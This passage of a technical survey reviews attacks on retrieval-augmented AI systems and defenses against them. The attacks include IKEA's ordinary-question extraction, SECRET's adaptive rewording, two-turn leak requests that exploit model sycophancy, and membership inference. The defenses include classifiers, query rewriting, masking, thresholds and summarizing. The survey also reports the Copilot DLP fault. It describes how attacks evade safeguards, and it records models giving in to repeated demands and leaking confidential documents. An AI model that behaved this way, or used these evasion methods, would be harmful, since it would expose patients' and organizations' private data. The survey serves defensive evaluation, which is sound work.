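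Zhang and colleagues don't report how many innocent requests their classifier stopped or altered. This gap is important for the disguised requests, which resemble work that users really ask for. A classifier strict enough to catch them would probably interfere with some of that work.

### Extraction by ordinary questions

A disguised request still asks for the documents, so a better classifier might learn to recognize it. Another class of attack never asks for them. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, introduced IKEA, which consists entirely of questions that an ordinary user might ask about the system's subject. The attacker knows only the general topic and uses the answers so far to choose new subjects, so that the questions gradually cover more of the knowledge base. (The version in *LeakDojo* is different, because Zhang and colleagues added a demand to copy so that they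 could score it like the other attacks.)

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on a system protected by an intent classifier, a keyword filter and an added instruction not to leak, allowing each attack 256 requests. The attacks RAG-Thief, DGEA and Pirates of the RAG extracted nothing from any of the five collections tested. Another attack, IKEA, had a 92% success rate on medical conversations, the same as without the defenses. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, a classifier also blocked most attack requests but was ineffective against IKEA.

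The 92% success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because a request counts as successful if the system doesn't refuse it. Any normal user would also score highly. When Wang and colleagues had a language model make up questions about the topic without IKEA's method of choosing subjects, 97% succeeded. IKEA's method improves coverage, which they measure as extraction efficiency, the number of different documents retrieved for answered questions divided by the most the attacker could have reached. This was 45% for the made-up questions and 87% for IKEA. But the measure counts a document as extracted even if the answer discloses nothing from it.

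A better test is whether the collected answers contain the facts. Wang and colleagues had a language model answer multiple-choice questions about Pokémon characters, using only what each attack had collected despite the three defenses. It got 92% right with IKEA's material and 17% with the blocked attacks, which had collected nothing. The collected answers shared little wording with the documents, with an average ROUGE-L score of 0.29 against the closest retrieved document. They revealed much of the content, but mostly in other words, so a filter that looks for copied passages would have found little.

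In a harder test, a system using a substitute knowledge base built from 512 requests correctly answered 43% of questions about a collection of 1,000 entries. The gap between 43% and 92% presumably reflects entries the attack never reached.

Whether such answers are leaks depends on what the operator wants to protect. Wang and colleagues are mostly concerned with copying, where a competitor rebuilds an expensive knowledge base from the answers of a public assistant. Each answer is harmless there, and the damage comes from the total. In a hospital, one answer can be enough. Suppose a nurse and a visitor both ask what medication Maria Keller is taking. The nurse should get an answer and the visitor should not, but the two requests can be identical, and a classifier that reads only the text has to treat them the same way. (Theoretical results on filtering make a more general version of this argument.)

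For bulk copying, at least, the sequence of requests is another possible signal, because 256 questions in a row may form a pattern that no single question shows. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors of this kind. One was a model they trained on sequences of requests from the attacks and from human users, and the other checked for shifts in meaning.

| Attack | Sequence detector, 1% false alarms | Sequence detector, 10% false alarms | Meaning detector, 1% false alarms | Meaning detector, 10% false alarms |
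|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| RAG-Thief | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| IKEA | 3% | 24% | 0% | 11% |

Detecting 11% of attacks while flagging 10% of innocent traffic is hardly better than flagging at random. The sequence detector did poorly even though its training data included IKEA's requests. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones. This cut IKEA's extraction efficiency on the Pokémon collection from 61% to 13%, but the share of test questions the system answered correctly fell from 94% to zero.

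### Testing for a document without asking about it

Membership inference can also work without hostile wording. In the attack by Naseh and colleagues, the attacker already has a copy of a document and wants to know whether it is in the knowledge base. The attacker asks 30 yes-or-no questions about the document's subject, chosen so that the system will need the document to answer them well. If most of the answers are right, the document is probably in the knowledge base. In some older methods, the attacker asks the system directly whether a text is in its context, which is easy to recognize.

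The GPT-4o classifier that caught most of the older attacks flagged 1.2% of these questions, and Lakera Guard flagged 5.0%. The test system also had a language model paraphrase every request, but this didn't help because a paraphrase of an honest-looking question is still a request for the same fact.

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three scientific and medical collections with four language models and reported AUCs between 0.927 and 0.995. AUC is the probability that a document in the knowledge base gets a higher score than one outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. Under a stricter measure, which allows the attack to be wrong about only 1% of the absent documents, it identifies between 26% and 91% of those that are present, depending on the model and the collection. The attack cost less than two cents per document.

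The attack needs a document long and specific enough to support 30 different questions, and Naseh and colleagues say that texts of two or three lines may not be enough. Maria Keller's 22-word record would be a poor target. The attack also gives wrong results when the knowledge base contains a similar document, or when the model can already answer the questions from its training.

Naseh and colleagues see no countermeasure that leaves the system as useful as before. The system could give wrong answers about the documents it has, but that would make it worthless to honest users. If it could answer just as well about documents it doesn't have, it wouldn't need the knowledge base.

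### Looking at the search results

Search results might reveal what a request is after even when its wording doesn't. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, proposed a detector that uses the request's similarity to each of the best-matching chunks instead of its wording. The idea is that an ordinary question matches several related records about equally well, while an attempt to get someone's personal details matches a single record much better than the rest.

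The detector takes the similarities of the k best matches, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ, and converts them into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

It then calculates how evenly the shares are spread. Entropy, H, is highest when all the shares are equal, and dividing it by its maximum gives a value between 0 and 1:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ), Ĥ = H / log k

The second ingredient is the margin M = s₁ − s₂, the lead of the best match over the runner-up. The detector rescales it to a value M̂ between 0 and 1. The final score combines the two:

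A = α(1 − Ĥ) + βM̂

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. If A reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default, the system refuses the request.

This invented example uses k = 3, the number of chunks that Lyu and colleagues retrieve. They don't give their values for α and β, so I set both to 1 and don't rescale the margin.

| Request | Similarities | 1 − Ĥ | Margin | Score A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
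| General question about pancreatitis | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | allowed |
| Request aimed at one patient's record | 0.90, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 | refused |

Unless α is much larger than β, almost all of the second score comes from the margin between the best match and the second-best. With three chunks and similarities between 0 and 1, the entropy part can't exceed about 0.11, even if the best match has a similarity of 1 and the others 0. Still, Lyu and colleagues find that the combined score works better than either part alone.

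RAG-CT was compared with four other defenses on medical conversations, with 100 requests per attack. Rephrasing has a model restate the request, and summarization shortens the retrieved text. The rule-based filter uses keywords and similar rules. Erase-and-check removes a request's text piece by piece and runs a safety filter on the shortened versions, which can expose a hostile part hidden by the surrounding text. The table shows the share of requests that made Llama 2 7B leak at least one personal detail, such as a name or phone number.

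| Defense | TGTB | PIDE | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 72% | 93% |
| Rephrasing | 71% | 48% | 43% | 100% |
| Summarization | 52% | 45% | 55% | 72% |
| Rule-based filter | 3% | 36% | 45% | 29% |
| Erase-and-check | 12% | 3% | 15% | 47% |
| RAG-CT | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

Rephrasing and summarization were the least effective defenses, and the Pirates of the RAG attack caused leaks slightly more often with rephrasing than with no defense. The rule-based filter, the simplest method in the table, beat erase-and-check on two of the four attacks. RAG-CT did best in every column, and its results with Qwen2-72B and ChatGPT-4 were similar. All of these models are old, but that matters less here than in other tests because RAG-CT decides from the search results alone.

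The zeros come from 100 requests, so they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The defense also looks less successful when Lyu and colleagues count passages. Pirates of the RAG still extracted 67 different passages despite RAG-CT, down from 212 without a defense. Lyu and colleagues define these as passages containing private information, but that can't be true of all 212, since they count only 97 personal details in them. The figure probably includes all leaked passages.

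The larger problem is that Lyu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They show that the scores of harmless and malicious requests have different distributions, but not how many harmless requests the detector would refuse at the threshold of 0.5. In a hospital, it could refuse many. A nurse who asks about Maria Keller's medication wants exactly one record, and a good search engine will rank that record far above the others, which RAG-CT treats as a sign of an attack. The detector seems better suited to systems where users ask general questions and have no reason to look up a particular person.

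Lyu and colleagues also didn't test an attack designed to evade their score, or one that uses only ordinary questions. The detector treats broad questions on a topic as harmless, so there is little reason to expect it to stop IKEA. The membership test by Naseh and colleagues might be easier to notice, because each question is about a single document.

*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes Mirabel, a detector for that case. It also uses the similarity scores, but when it flags a request, it removes the one document the request seems to target and lets the system answer from the rest, rather than refusing. Other requests go through unchanged, so most users would notice nothing. False alarms would affect people with very specific questions, who would lose the document most likely to contain their answer.

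## Rewriting the request and masking private values

An intent classifier determines how a request is handled but usually doesn't change its wording. With query rewriting, the model that has the confidential documents never receives the user's original wording.

### How rewriting removes a leak instruction

As a defense, query rewriting has three steps:

1. The user's message goes to the rewriter, typically a small, cheap model. Its instructions describe the subject that the assistant covers.
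2. The rewriter restates the message as a request about that subject.
3. The search and the main model receive only the restatement.

Suppose a hospital assistant receives these two messages, shown here only in outline:

| The user sends | The rewriter passes on |
|---|---|
| A question about visiting hours, followed by a demand for the text of the retrieved documents | The question about visiting hours |
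| Only the demand for the text of the retrieved documents | The same demand in other words |

The demand in the first message is unrelated to visiting hours, so a restatement of the question should omit it. The second message contains nothing to restate except the demand.

The rewriter can work without access to the documents or the main model's system prompt. Without that access, it has no confidential data to leak, even if a user misleads it.

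### Two leak requests in a row

The most detailed test of rewriting is *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (March 2024), by Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues at Salesforce. They attacked ten models. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, were closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The other three, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, were open models that anyone can download. The researchers took 200 short documents from each of four fields (news, finance, law and medicine) and had GPT-4 write a question about each document. For every question, the context contained the operator's instructions and the two most relevant documents.

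Each conversation had two turns. The first message combined the question with a leak instruction that looked like a routine closing task. The second contained only a complaint that the model had forgotten to provide the material and a repeated request for it. Such complaints exploit sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give in when a user objects.

With no defense, the first message succeeded in 17.7% of cases and the second in 86.2%. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so a test with single messages would have made it look almost safe. Gemini 1.0 Pro's rate rose least, from 28.7% to 43.2%. Its rate on medical documents was 3%, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Google's own content filter blocked many of those requests.

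They counted a leak when the ROUGE-L recall of the instructions or the documents reached 0.90, a much stricter rule than the usual 0.5. In a check of 200 answers by hand, this rule found every leak. But only 64% of the first-turn answers it flagged were real leaks, so the true first-turn rate may be closer to 11%. (The paper's discussion says that the low precision probably makes the leakage look smaller than it is, but when no leaks are missed, false alarms can only make it look larger.)

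The researchers then tried seven defenses that need no access to the model's weights. The table gives the success rates that remained with three of them and with all seven together.

| Defense | Closed models, first turn | Closed models, second turn | Open models, first turn | Open models, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 82.2% | 18.9% | 92.7% |
| Query rewriting | 0.3% | 49.8% | 1.3% | 84.8% |
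| Answers in a fixed data format | 4.1% | 67.8% | 7.3% | 64.5% |
| Instruction to refuse leak requests | 11.5% | 32.0% | 18.5% | 97.3% |
| All seven defenses | 0.0% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 59.8% |

On the first turn, rewriting was the best single defense for closed models, cutting the leak rate by 16.8 percentage points. On the second turn, rewriting cut it by 32.4 points, while a plain instruction to refuse cut it by 50.2. Marking the sections of the prompt with tags made leaks slightly more common, and so did adding sample answers on the first turn, probably because the samples leaked.

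The 59.8% figure for open models reflects the three models tested more than open models in general. Phi-3-mini, a small open model that the researchers tested separately, leaked in 95.5% of second turns without defenses and in 0.2% with all of them. Extra training on more than 1,300 leak attempts did not reduce its leaks when it had no other defense.

Rewriting added an average of 58 tokens (short pieces of text) to each request, compared with 383 for five of the other defenses combined, but it requires a second model call, so users wait longer. Agarwal and colleagues measured leaks but not whether rewriting made ordinary answers worse. In one of their few published samples, the rewriter, GPT-3.5, turned a question about an unsolved problem in computational biology into a phrase that was no longer a question.

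### Why the second message got through

In the same samples, the rewriter removed the added leak request from the first turn and left the question, about the minimum salary for skilled workers moving to Britain, nearly unchanged. On the second turn, it dropped the complaint but kept the request for the instructions and documents. This restatement is accurate, because the whole message was a leak request.

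A side experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that rewriting may have helped on the second turn mainly by removing the leak instruction from the first. The second message complains about a forgotten task, which is less convincing if the conversation contains no such task. When the researchers left the leak instruction out of the first message and sent the second as usual, without any defense, closed models leaked in 50.4% of cases, compared with 49.8% with rewriting. The two rates were also close for Claude 1.3 (93.0% and 92.5%) and GPT-4 (46.0% and 50.0%). This doesn't explain every model's results. GPT-3.5 leaked far less with rewriting (10.5%) than in the side experiment (46.5%), and Claude 2.1 leaked more.

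An operator could tell the rewriter to pass on only the parts of a request that belong to the assistant's task, and to drop the request if no part does. The rewriter would then have to classify requests as legitimate or not, so it would miss the same attacks as an intent classifier. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested already cleaned requests in this way, and disguised attacks still got past it. Ordinary questions like those of the IKEA attack would also get through, because they are about the permitted subject.

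Another option is to examine the whole conversation. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that defenses which judge one request at a time are unlikely to stop an attack spread over several. Their software, AdvGuard, first checks each request on its own, then links it to the most similar earlier request in the session if the two are similar enough. A small neural network judges whether the pattern of links looks like repeated attempts to get the same text.

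In tests with two automated attacks that adjusted to AdvGuard's refusals, leakage of the system prompt was at most 0.01 for exact copies and 0.09 for partial ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless traffic. It did much better than the sequence detector that missed nearly all of IKEA, but its task is easier, because attempts to extract one system prompt tend to resemble each other, while IKEA deliberately changes the subject. The two-message attack would give AdvGuard hardly any history, so stopping it would depend mostly on the check of single requests. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their requests over several accounts.

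### Paraphrasing, and newer tests

Some systems only ask the second model to paraphrase the request, without requiring the result to fit a permitted task. This should be a weaker defense, because a good paraphrase keeps everything the user asked for.

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing against an extraction attack that estimates which topics a knowledge base covers and then targets those it has not reached. Its requests combine a realistic question with an instruction to output the retrieved text. With no defense, 250 requests to a system running Llama 2 7B extracted 594 different chunks of medical conversations. A version of the attack aimed at personal data collected 349 personal details, with 62% of requests leaking at least one.

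For the defense, Llama 2 13B wrote five paraphrases of each request, and the system retrieved three chunks for each paraphrase. The number of extracted chunks stayed high, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without exact figures. But the test may have been unfair to paraphrasing. Five searches can return up to 15 chunks, compared with three for the undefended system, so the defense may have given the model more confidential text. Ordinary rewriters in RAG systems also produce several versions of a request to widen the search.

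Paraphrasing also did poorly in other tests. It was one of the two weakest defenses in the RAG-CT experiments by Lyu, Wang and colleagues. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing users' questions would keep documents planted by an attacker out of the search results. Paraphrasing typically lowered the rate at which those documents turned up by less than 10%, because the search matches meaning, not wording.

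Rewriting the answer can work better than rewriting the request. In *BudgetLeak* (2025), a study of membership inference, GPT-4o paraphrased either the request or the answer. Paraphrasing answers reduced one older attack to an AUC of 0.584, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. The study's own attack, which relies less on the wording of the answers, still reached 0.991.

The best recent result for a model that sanitizes text comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Its sanitizer cleaned data returned by tools, such as the contents of an email, and cut attacks through planted instructions to near zero with both closed and open models. Cleaning a user's request is harder. An email rarely needs to contain instructions for the assistant, so the sanitizer can remove any it finds, but it can't do the same to a user's request, which consists of instructions.

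It is still uncertain how much rewriting helps current models resist leak requests from users, and leaks remain common. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent leak requests to 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 (89%) revealed their system prompts. About 52% of the applications that leaked had an instruction against revealing the prompt. Most of the leaked prompts contained only the application's own rules, but 4.7% contained material from a knowledge base and 1.6% contained access credentials.

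Yang and colleagues also looked for the reason in the models' attention, which sets how much each earlier part of the context influences the next piece of text. In successful attacks, attention shifted early in the answer from the operator's instruction to the user's leak request. This is an argument for rewriting, because a leak request that never reaches the main model can't draw its attention. However, they did not include query rewriting among the seven defenses they compared.

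### Masking private values

Rewriting a request may not remove the private values in it. If a doctor asks about a dose for a patient aged 46, the age has to stay in some form. Masking, the kind of sanitization that protects data from the company running the model, replaces such values before the prompt leaves the user's computer or the organization's network.

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) divides private values into two kinds. For names, card numbers and phone numbers, the model normally needs only a value in the right format, but it may need to calculate with ages, salaries and account balances. A named-entity recognizer finds the values, and the software then treats the two kinds differently.

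The software encrypts values of the first kind with format-preserving encryption. It uses a secret key to turn each value into another with the same format, so a nine-digit social security number becomes a different nine-digit number. When the answer comes back, the software uses the key to restore the originals. Unlike *PromptGraph*, it does not need to store a table of replacements. The same value always gets the same replacement under a given key, which keeps a long conversation consistent but may also let the company see that two prompts concern the same person.

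GPT-4 answered questions about a document more accurately when the replacements for private values kept the original format. In a test with 31 questions about facts in the document, it answered all of them correctly with format-preserving encryption. It got 22 right when the replacements were random strings and 24 when they had the wrong format, such as an eight-digit zip code.

### Adding noise to numbers

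Values of the second kind receive random noise under a rule called metric differential privacy. For two possible true values x and x′ and any output y, the noise mechanism M has to satisfy

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·|x − x′|) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. If two possible true values are close together, each output is about equally likely for both, so it is hard to tell from the output which one is correct. The protection weakens as the two values get further apart. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues meet the rule by choosing each possible output i with a probability proportional to e^(−ε·|x − i|/2), where x is the true value. This makes the true value the most likely output and distant values rare.

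The middle columns of the next table show what this formula gives for Maria Keller's age of 46, with outputs from 1 to 100. The last column shows the median error that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured when GPT-4o answered questions about company accounts with noise in the figures.

| ε | Age stays 46 | Age within 5 years of 46 | Median error, financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 26% | 40% |
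| 0.5 | 12% | 75% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 24% | 94% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 46% | 99.6% | 2.4% |

An error of 4% would hardly matter in advice on monthly savings but would be unacceptable in an audit. Without noise, the median error was zero. The software can't correct the answer afterward because it doesn't store the noise it added.

Suppose ε = 1 and the company knows that the patient is either 46 or 47, and considers both equally likely. After seeing the noisy age, it can guess correctly at most 73% of the time. If the choice is between 46 and 56, the limit rises to 99.995%, so the guarantee hides the patient's exact age but not their approximate age.

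Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also state a theorem about the whole system. As printed, it limits the attacker's advantage to e^(lε) plus a negligible amount, where l is the largest difference between the protected numbers. The advantage can't exceed 1 and e^(lε) is never less than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The useful guarantee for numbers is the inequality above.

If a prompt contains several numbers, the software divides ε among them, so each one gets more noise. It can avoid some of this extra noise when the numbers depend on each other. For a monthly and an annual salary, it adds noise to the monthly figure and multiplies the result by 12 to get the annual one. If it added noise to each separately, the two figures would no longer match, and the model might give a confused answer.

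### How useful the answers remain

Masking harms answers least when they do not depend on the hidden values. When GPT-4o translated English into German, replacing names lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, only from 0.287 to 0.278. The system also answered every question correctly in two RAG tests, one on comparing card balances and one on finding online order details. In these tests, the software masked the question and the retrieved text together, so each value had the same replacement in both. A hospital could similarly search its own files with the real name, then mask the question and results together before sending them out.

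In a harder test, the software replaced the characters' names in summaries of books and films, and the models answered questions about the altered summaries. The similarity between these answers and answers from the original text was 0.934 for GPT-4o and about 0.84 for Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5, compared with 0.146 for answers to unrelated questions.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared their system with PAPILLON, which has a local model rewrite the whole request without the private details. PAPILLON scored lower with GPT-4o, at 0.854, and 80% of the requests it sent out still identified the characters. As with leak requests, a question about a particular person is hard to restate without saying who the person is. Encryption avoids this problem because the model can answer a question about a person under any name, as long as the accompanying text uses the same name.

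### What the company can still read

Prϵϵmpt protects only values that are sensitive on their own and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat information revealed by context as outside the system's scope. In Maria Keller's record, Prϵϵmpt would replace the name and probably change the age by a year or two, but the company could still read the other details that might identify her.

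The system also fails to mask any value that the recognizer misses. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained their own recognizer, which had an F1 of 1.00 for names and between 0.86 and 0.94 for amounts of money, depending on the language. They tested it on 50 held-out texts per category and language from the same dataset they had used for training, so it may do worse on unfamiliar text.

Restoring the values can introduce errors too. If the model's output contains a name that was not in the prompt, the software may "decrypt" it into a different name. Users can prevent this by giving the software the original prompt, so that it restores only values that occur there.

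Grötzner and Tippe's privacy gateway covers some of what Prϵϵmpt leaves out. But it relies on a language model to judge what is revealing, so it can't offer a mathematical guarantee even for the values it changes.

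## Withholding, redacting or summarizing retrieved documents

Masking hides private values from the company that runs the model. To protect stored documents from the person asking, the operator can instead remove or edit search results before the model reads them, because the model can't repeat a passage from the knowledge base that it never received. Dropping or editing a patient's file at this stage can also prevent accidental leaks.

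| Method | What it examines | What it removes | What the model still receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | How well each chunk matches the request | Poor matches | Good matches, in full |
| Reranking | The same, more precisely | All but the few best matches | Those few, in full |
| Dilution | Nothing (the operator adds public documents) | Private chunks that public ones outrank | The other private chunks, in full |
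| Labels | A sensitivity label on the whole document | Documents with certain labels | All other documents, in full |
| Redaction | The text of each chunk | Names, numbers or other listed details | The rest of the text |
| Summarizing | The text of each chunk | The original wording and some detail | The main facts |

Thresholds, reranking and dilution all depend on relevance, so they don't distinguish confidential passages from harmless ones. They can still reduce leakage, because many extraction attacks use search text that has little to do with the documents.

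### Six attacks against four defenses

The broadest comparison is a benchmark that Qi and colleagues presented at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. They ran six attacks on four collections: medical conversations, company emails, text about Harry Potter and entries about Pokémon. They tested four defenses: a classifier that blocks hostile requests, a similarity threshold, a system-prompt instruction not to reveal raw or private text, and an instruction to summarize.

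Search coverage measures how much of a collection an attack reaches. It is the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total number of search results. The table shows the average search coverage over the four collections.

| Attack | Text used to steer the search | No defense | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TT | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| R-TK | Random word pieces | 20.3% | 11.2% |
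| R-EB | Word pieces tuned to match random Wikipedia sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Word pieces tuned to differ from documents already found | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak (a later version of RAG-Thief) | New sentences and continuations of extracted text | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions about the subject | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold roughly halved coverage for the four attacks that use random or artificial text, but had little effect on CopyBreak. Coverage rose for IKEA, probably because it is calculated as the number of different documents divided by the number of search results. If 100 results contain 25 different documents, coverage is 25%. If a threshold removes 40 of those results but only 6 of the different documents, coverage rises to 19/60, or 32%, even though the attacker has received less.

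Qi and colleagues also varied the cosine similarity cutoff. A cutoff of 0.3 filtered out much of what R-EB and DGEA retrieved, since their matches typically scored around 0.2. Matches for CopyBreak and IKEA scored around 0.4 and mostly passed. At 0.5 and 0.7, coverage fell close to zero for nearly every attack, but honest users also lost many of the documents they needed. This loss is hard to avoid when blocking IKEA, because its questions are much like an honest user's and should score about as well.

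The other defenses were also weak against IKEA. The classifier blocked most requests from every other attack. The system-prompt instruction reduced both copying and the share of successful requests for most attacks, but it had little effect on IKEA because IKEA's queries never request a copy and the answers rarely look sensitive enough to trigger a refusal.

Summarizing reduced copying in all six attacks. The word-overlap score for the DGEA attack fell from 53.4 to 20.8 on Chinese medical conversations and from 99.0 to 12.9 on Vietnamese ones. Some of this reduction is real protection, because when the search text is random, the retrieved documents contain nothing relevant to summarize and the model may return an empty answer. But the defense is only an instruction, so the model still receives every chunk in full.

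DGEA worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the system, so keeping that choice secret helps somewhat, but IKEA and CopyBreak worked about equally well either way. Of the knowledge base formats, overlapping chunks of fixed length leaked the least private information per word retrieved. Databases that store facts as short triplets, such as "Maria Keller – admitted with – pancreatitis", leaked more because they leave out the harmless text in between.

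### The SECRET attack

In the main comparison of that benchmark, every attack except IKEA used the same command to copy the documents, whichever defense it faced. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested SECRET, an attack that adapts to the system. SECRET automatically searches for a wording of the request that the model will obey. It also bases new search text on documents it has already extracted, which leads it to similar documents.

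The knowledge base held 1,000 medical conversations, and each request retrieved 10, so an attacker needed at least 100 requests to see everything. He and colleagues report the share extracted after 100 and 300 requests. A document counts as extracted if the copy differs from it by at most about 10% of the characters.

Instructions in the system prompt stopped most older attacks. With such an instruction in place, five attacks other than SECRET extracted nothing from systems running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini, and at most 16.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17.8% with DeepSeek-V3. SECRET extracted 34.0% with Claude and between 45.7% and 49.4% with the others. Its result after 100 requests varied by less than three percentage points across four different instructions. These models are no longer current, but the comparison shows that a defense can depend heavily on the attacker not adapting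 to it.

The similarity threshold was also a weak defense, and it hurt honest users much more than the attacker. One setting removed about half of the relevant documents from the search results, but SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the collection in its first 100 requests, compared with roughly 29% in similar tests without a threshold.

This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who nearly stopped extraction with a cutoff of 0.5. He and colleagues set a maximum distance of 0.85 instead of a minimum similarity. For vectors of length 1, the two are related by

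distance² = 2 − 2 cos(q, d)

so a distance of 0.85 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.64, which is nominally stricter than 0.5. But embedding models differ in how highly they score unrelated texts, so the same cutoff can be strict with one model and lenient with another. SECRET's search text also resembles the documents, because it is partly based on them. Operators would have to choose a cutoff using their own search engine and real questions.

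### Returning fewer documents, or adding public ones

Retrieving fewer documents per request mostly slows an attacker down. He and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 20 and gave SECRET the minimum number of requests for each setting, 200 at 5 documents and 50 at 20. It extracted about 30% either way. Slowing an attacker may still help if the operator limits each user's requests.

Reranking has much the same effect, since it passes on only the top-ranked chunks. There is little reason to expect more protection from it, because a reranker favors the passages that best answer the request, and those may be confidential. According to Qi and colleagues, the original IKEA experiments already used a reranker that kept 4 of 16 chunks, so IKEA achieved its high success rates against a system with reranking.

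An operator can dilute the knowledge base with public documents, hoping that an attacker will retrieve those instead. He et al. mixed the medical conversations with Wikipedia text, using between 200 and 1,000 public documents for every 1,000 private ones. After 100 requests, SECRET had extracted 21.3% to 23.6% of the private documents, depending on the ratio. After 300 requests, it had extracted 44.2% with the least public text and 33.5% with the most.

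The public text made it harder for SECRET to find new groups of private documents, but once it found one, it could search for similar documents. A good search engine also limits dilution, because it ranks unrelated Wikipedia text below the medical records for any medical request. Public documents on the same subjects might rank higher, but honest users would then get them too.

### What a summary leaves behind

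A separate model can rewrite the retrieved documents before the answering model sees them. This is stronger than the summarizing instruction in the KDD benchmark, because the original text never reaches the model that the user can influence. He et al. tested rephrasing, which keeps the meaning but avoids long copied passages, and summarizing, which also shortens the text. To measure usefulness, they had GPT-5.4 compare answers to normal questions with and without the rewriting, so a score of 50% means no loss of usefulness.

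| Treatment of documents | Extracted after 100 requests | Extracted after 300 requests | Similarity in meaning | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 45.5% | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| Rephrasing | 21.6% | 36.7% | 0.974 | 37.1% |
| Summarizing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.911 | 19.6% |

The measure almost guarantees zeros for summarizing, because a text more than 10% shorter than the original can't match it to within 10% of the characters, whatever it reveals. As He and colleagues point out, the summaries still kept much of the original meaning, with a similarity of 0.911.

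A summary also has to leave out the confidential details. A short summary of Maria Keller's record would probably keep the pancreatitis and the drinking, since those are the main medical facts, and drop the exact date. To protect her, the summarizer would have to identify the confidential details and remove them, which is redaction.

Operators can also rewrite the whole knowledge base in advance, as SAGE does. Qi and colleagues tested it on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, where it lowered the average similarity between answers and source text to 53.1 out of 100, the lowest of the four defenses they compared on this measure. They consider it too expensive for large collections and estimate that rewriting 517,000 emails would cost $6,097 and take more than ten days. That is about 1.2 cents per email, which many companies could afford, although they would also have to process every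 new or changed document. The bigger problem is that everyone, including staff with full access, would get answers from the rewritten version.

### When Copilot ignored the label

Sensitivity labels let software withhold whole documents instead of rewriting them. An employee or a classifier labels a document, for example as "Highly Confidential", and a rule specifies which labels to exclude. In Microsoft 365, data loss prevention (DLP) rules can keep labeled items out of the answers of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs.

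In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized labeled emails that a DLP rule should have excluded, as Microsoft acknowledged in a notice quoted by Windows Central. The fault began on January 21, according to Fox News. It affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages can contain whole threads, including other people's emails.

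In Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft later said that it had fixed the fault worldwide, that the emails were the users' own, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. GMX reports that a support notice for England's National Health Service, which appeared to be affected, attributed the fault to a "code issue", and that the service said no patient information had been exposed. By these accounts, the system failed to withhold documents from the model but did not give confidential text to an outsider. Access checks separate from the labels limited the harm.

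The labels in the Copilot fault were correct, so an audit of them would have found nothing wrong. Mislabeling is a different problem. If someone marks a salary list as "General", for example, the filter works as designed but lets the document through. Better training or a better classifier can reduce such mistakes, within the general limits of detectors, but neither would have prevented the Copilot fault.

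A correctly labeled document can also fall outside the rule's scope. The Copilot rule covers emails sent since January 1, 2025, but not calendar invitations, according to Microsoft's documentation. For a long time it covered files only if they were stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that Copilot looked up each label through the file's online address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Under a new design, the office program supplies the label. The change was due to reach all customers in June 2026, according to Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026).

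Excluding a document may not hide everything about it. Microsoft noted that a 2025 preview version of Copilot could still list an excluded item among the sources of an answer, although it didn't use the item's content. A title such as "Layoffs in the Leipzig office" may itself reveal confidential information.

An administrator can test enforcement by putting an invented fact in labeled test items, storing one item in each kind of location, and asking the assistant about the fact. Testing the Sent folder this way in late January 2026 would probably have exposed the fault.

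### Redacting before the model answers

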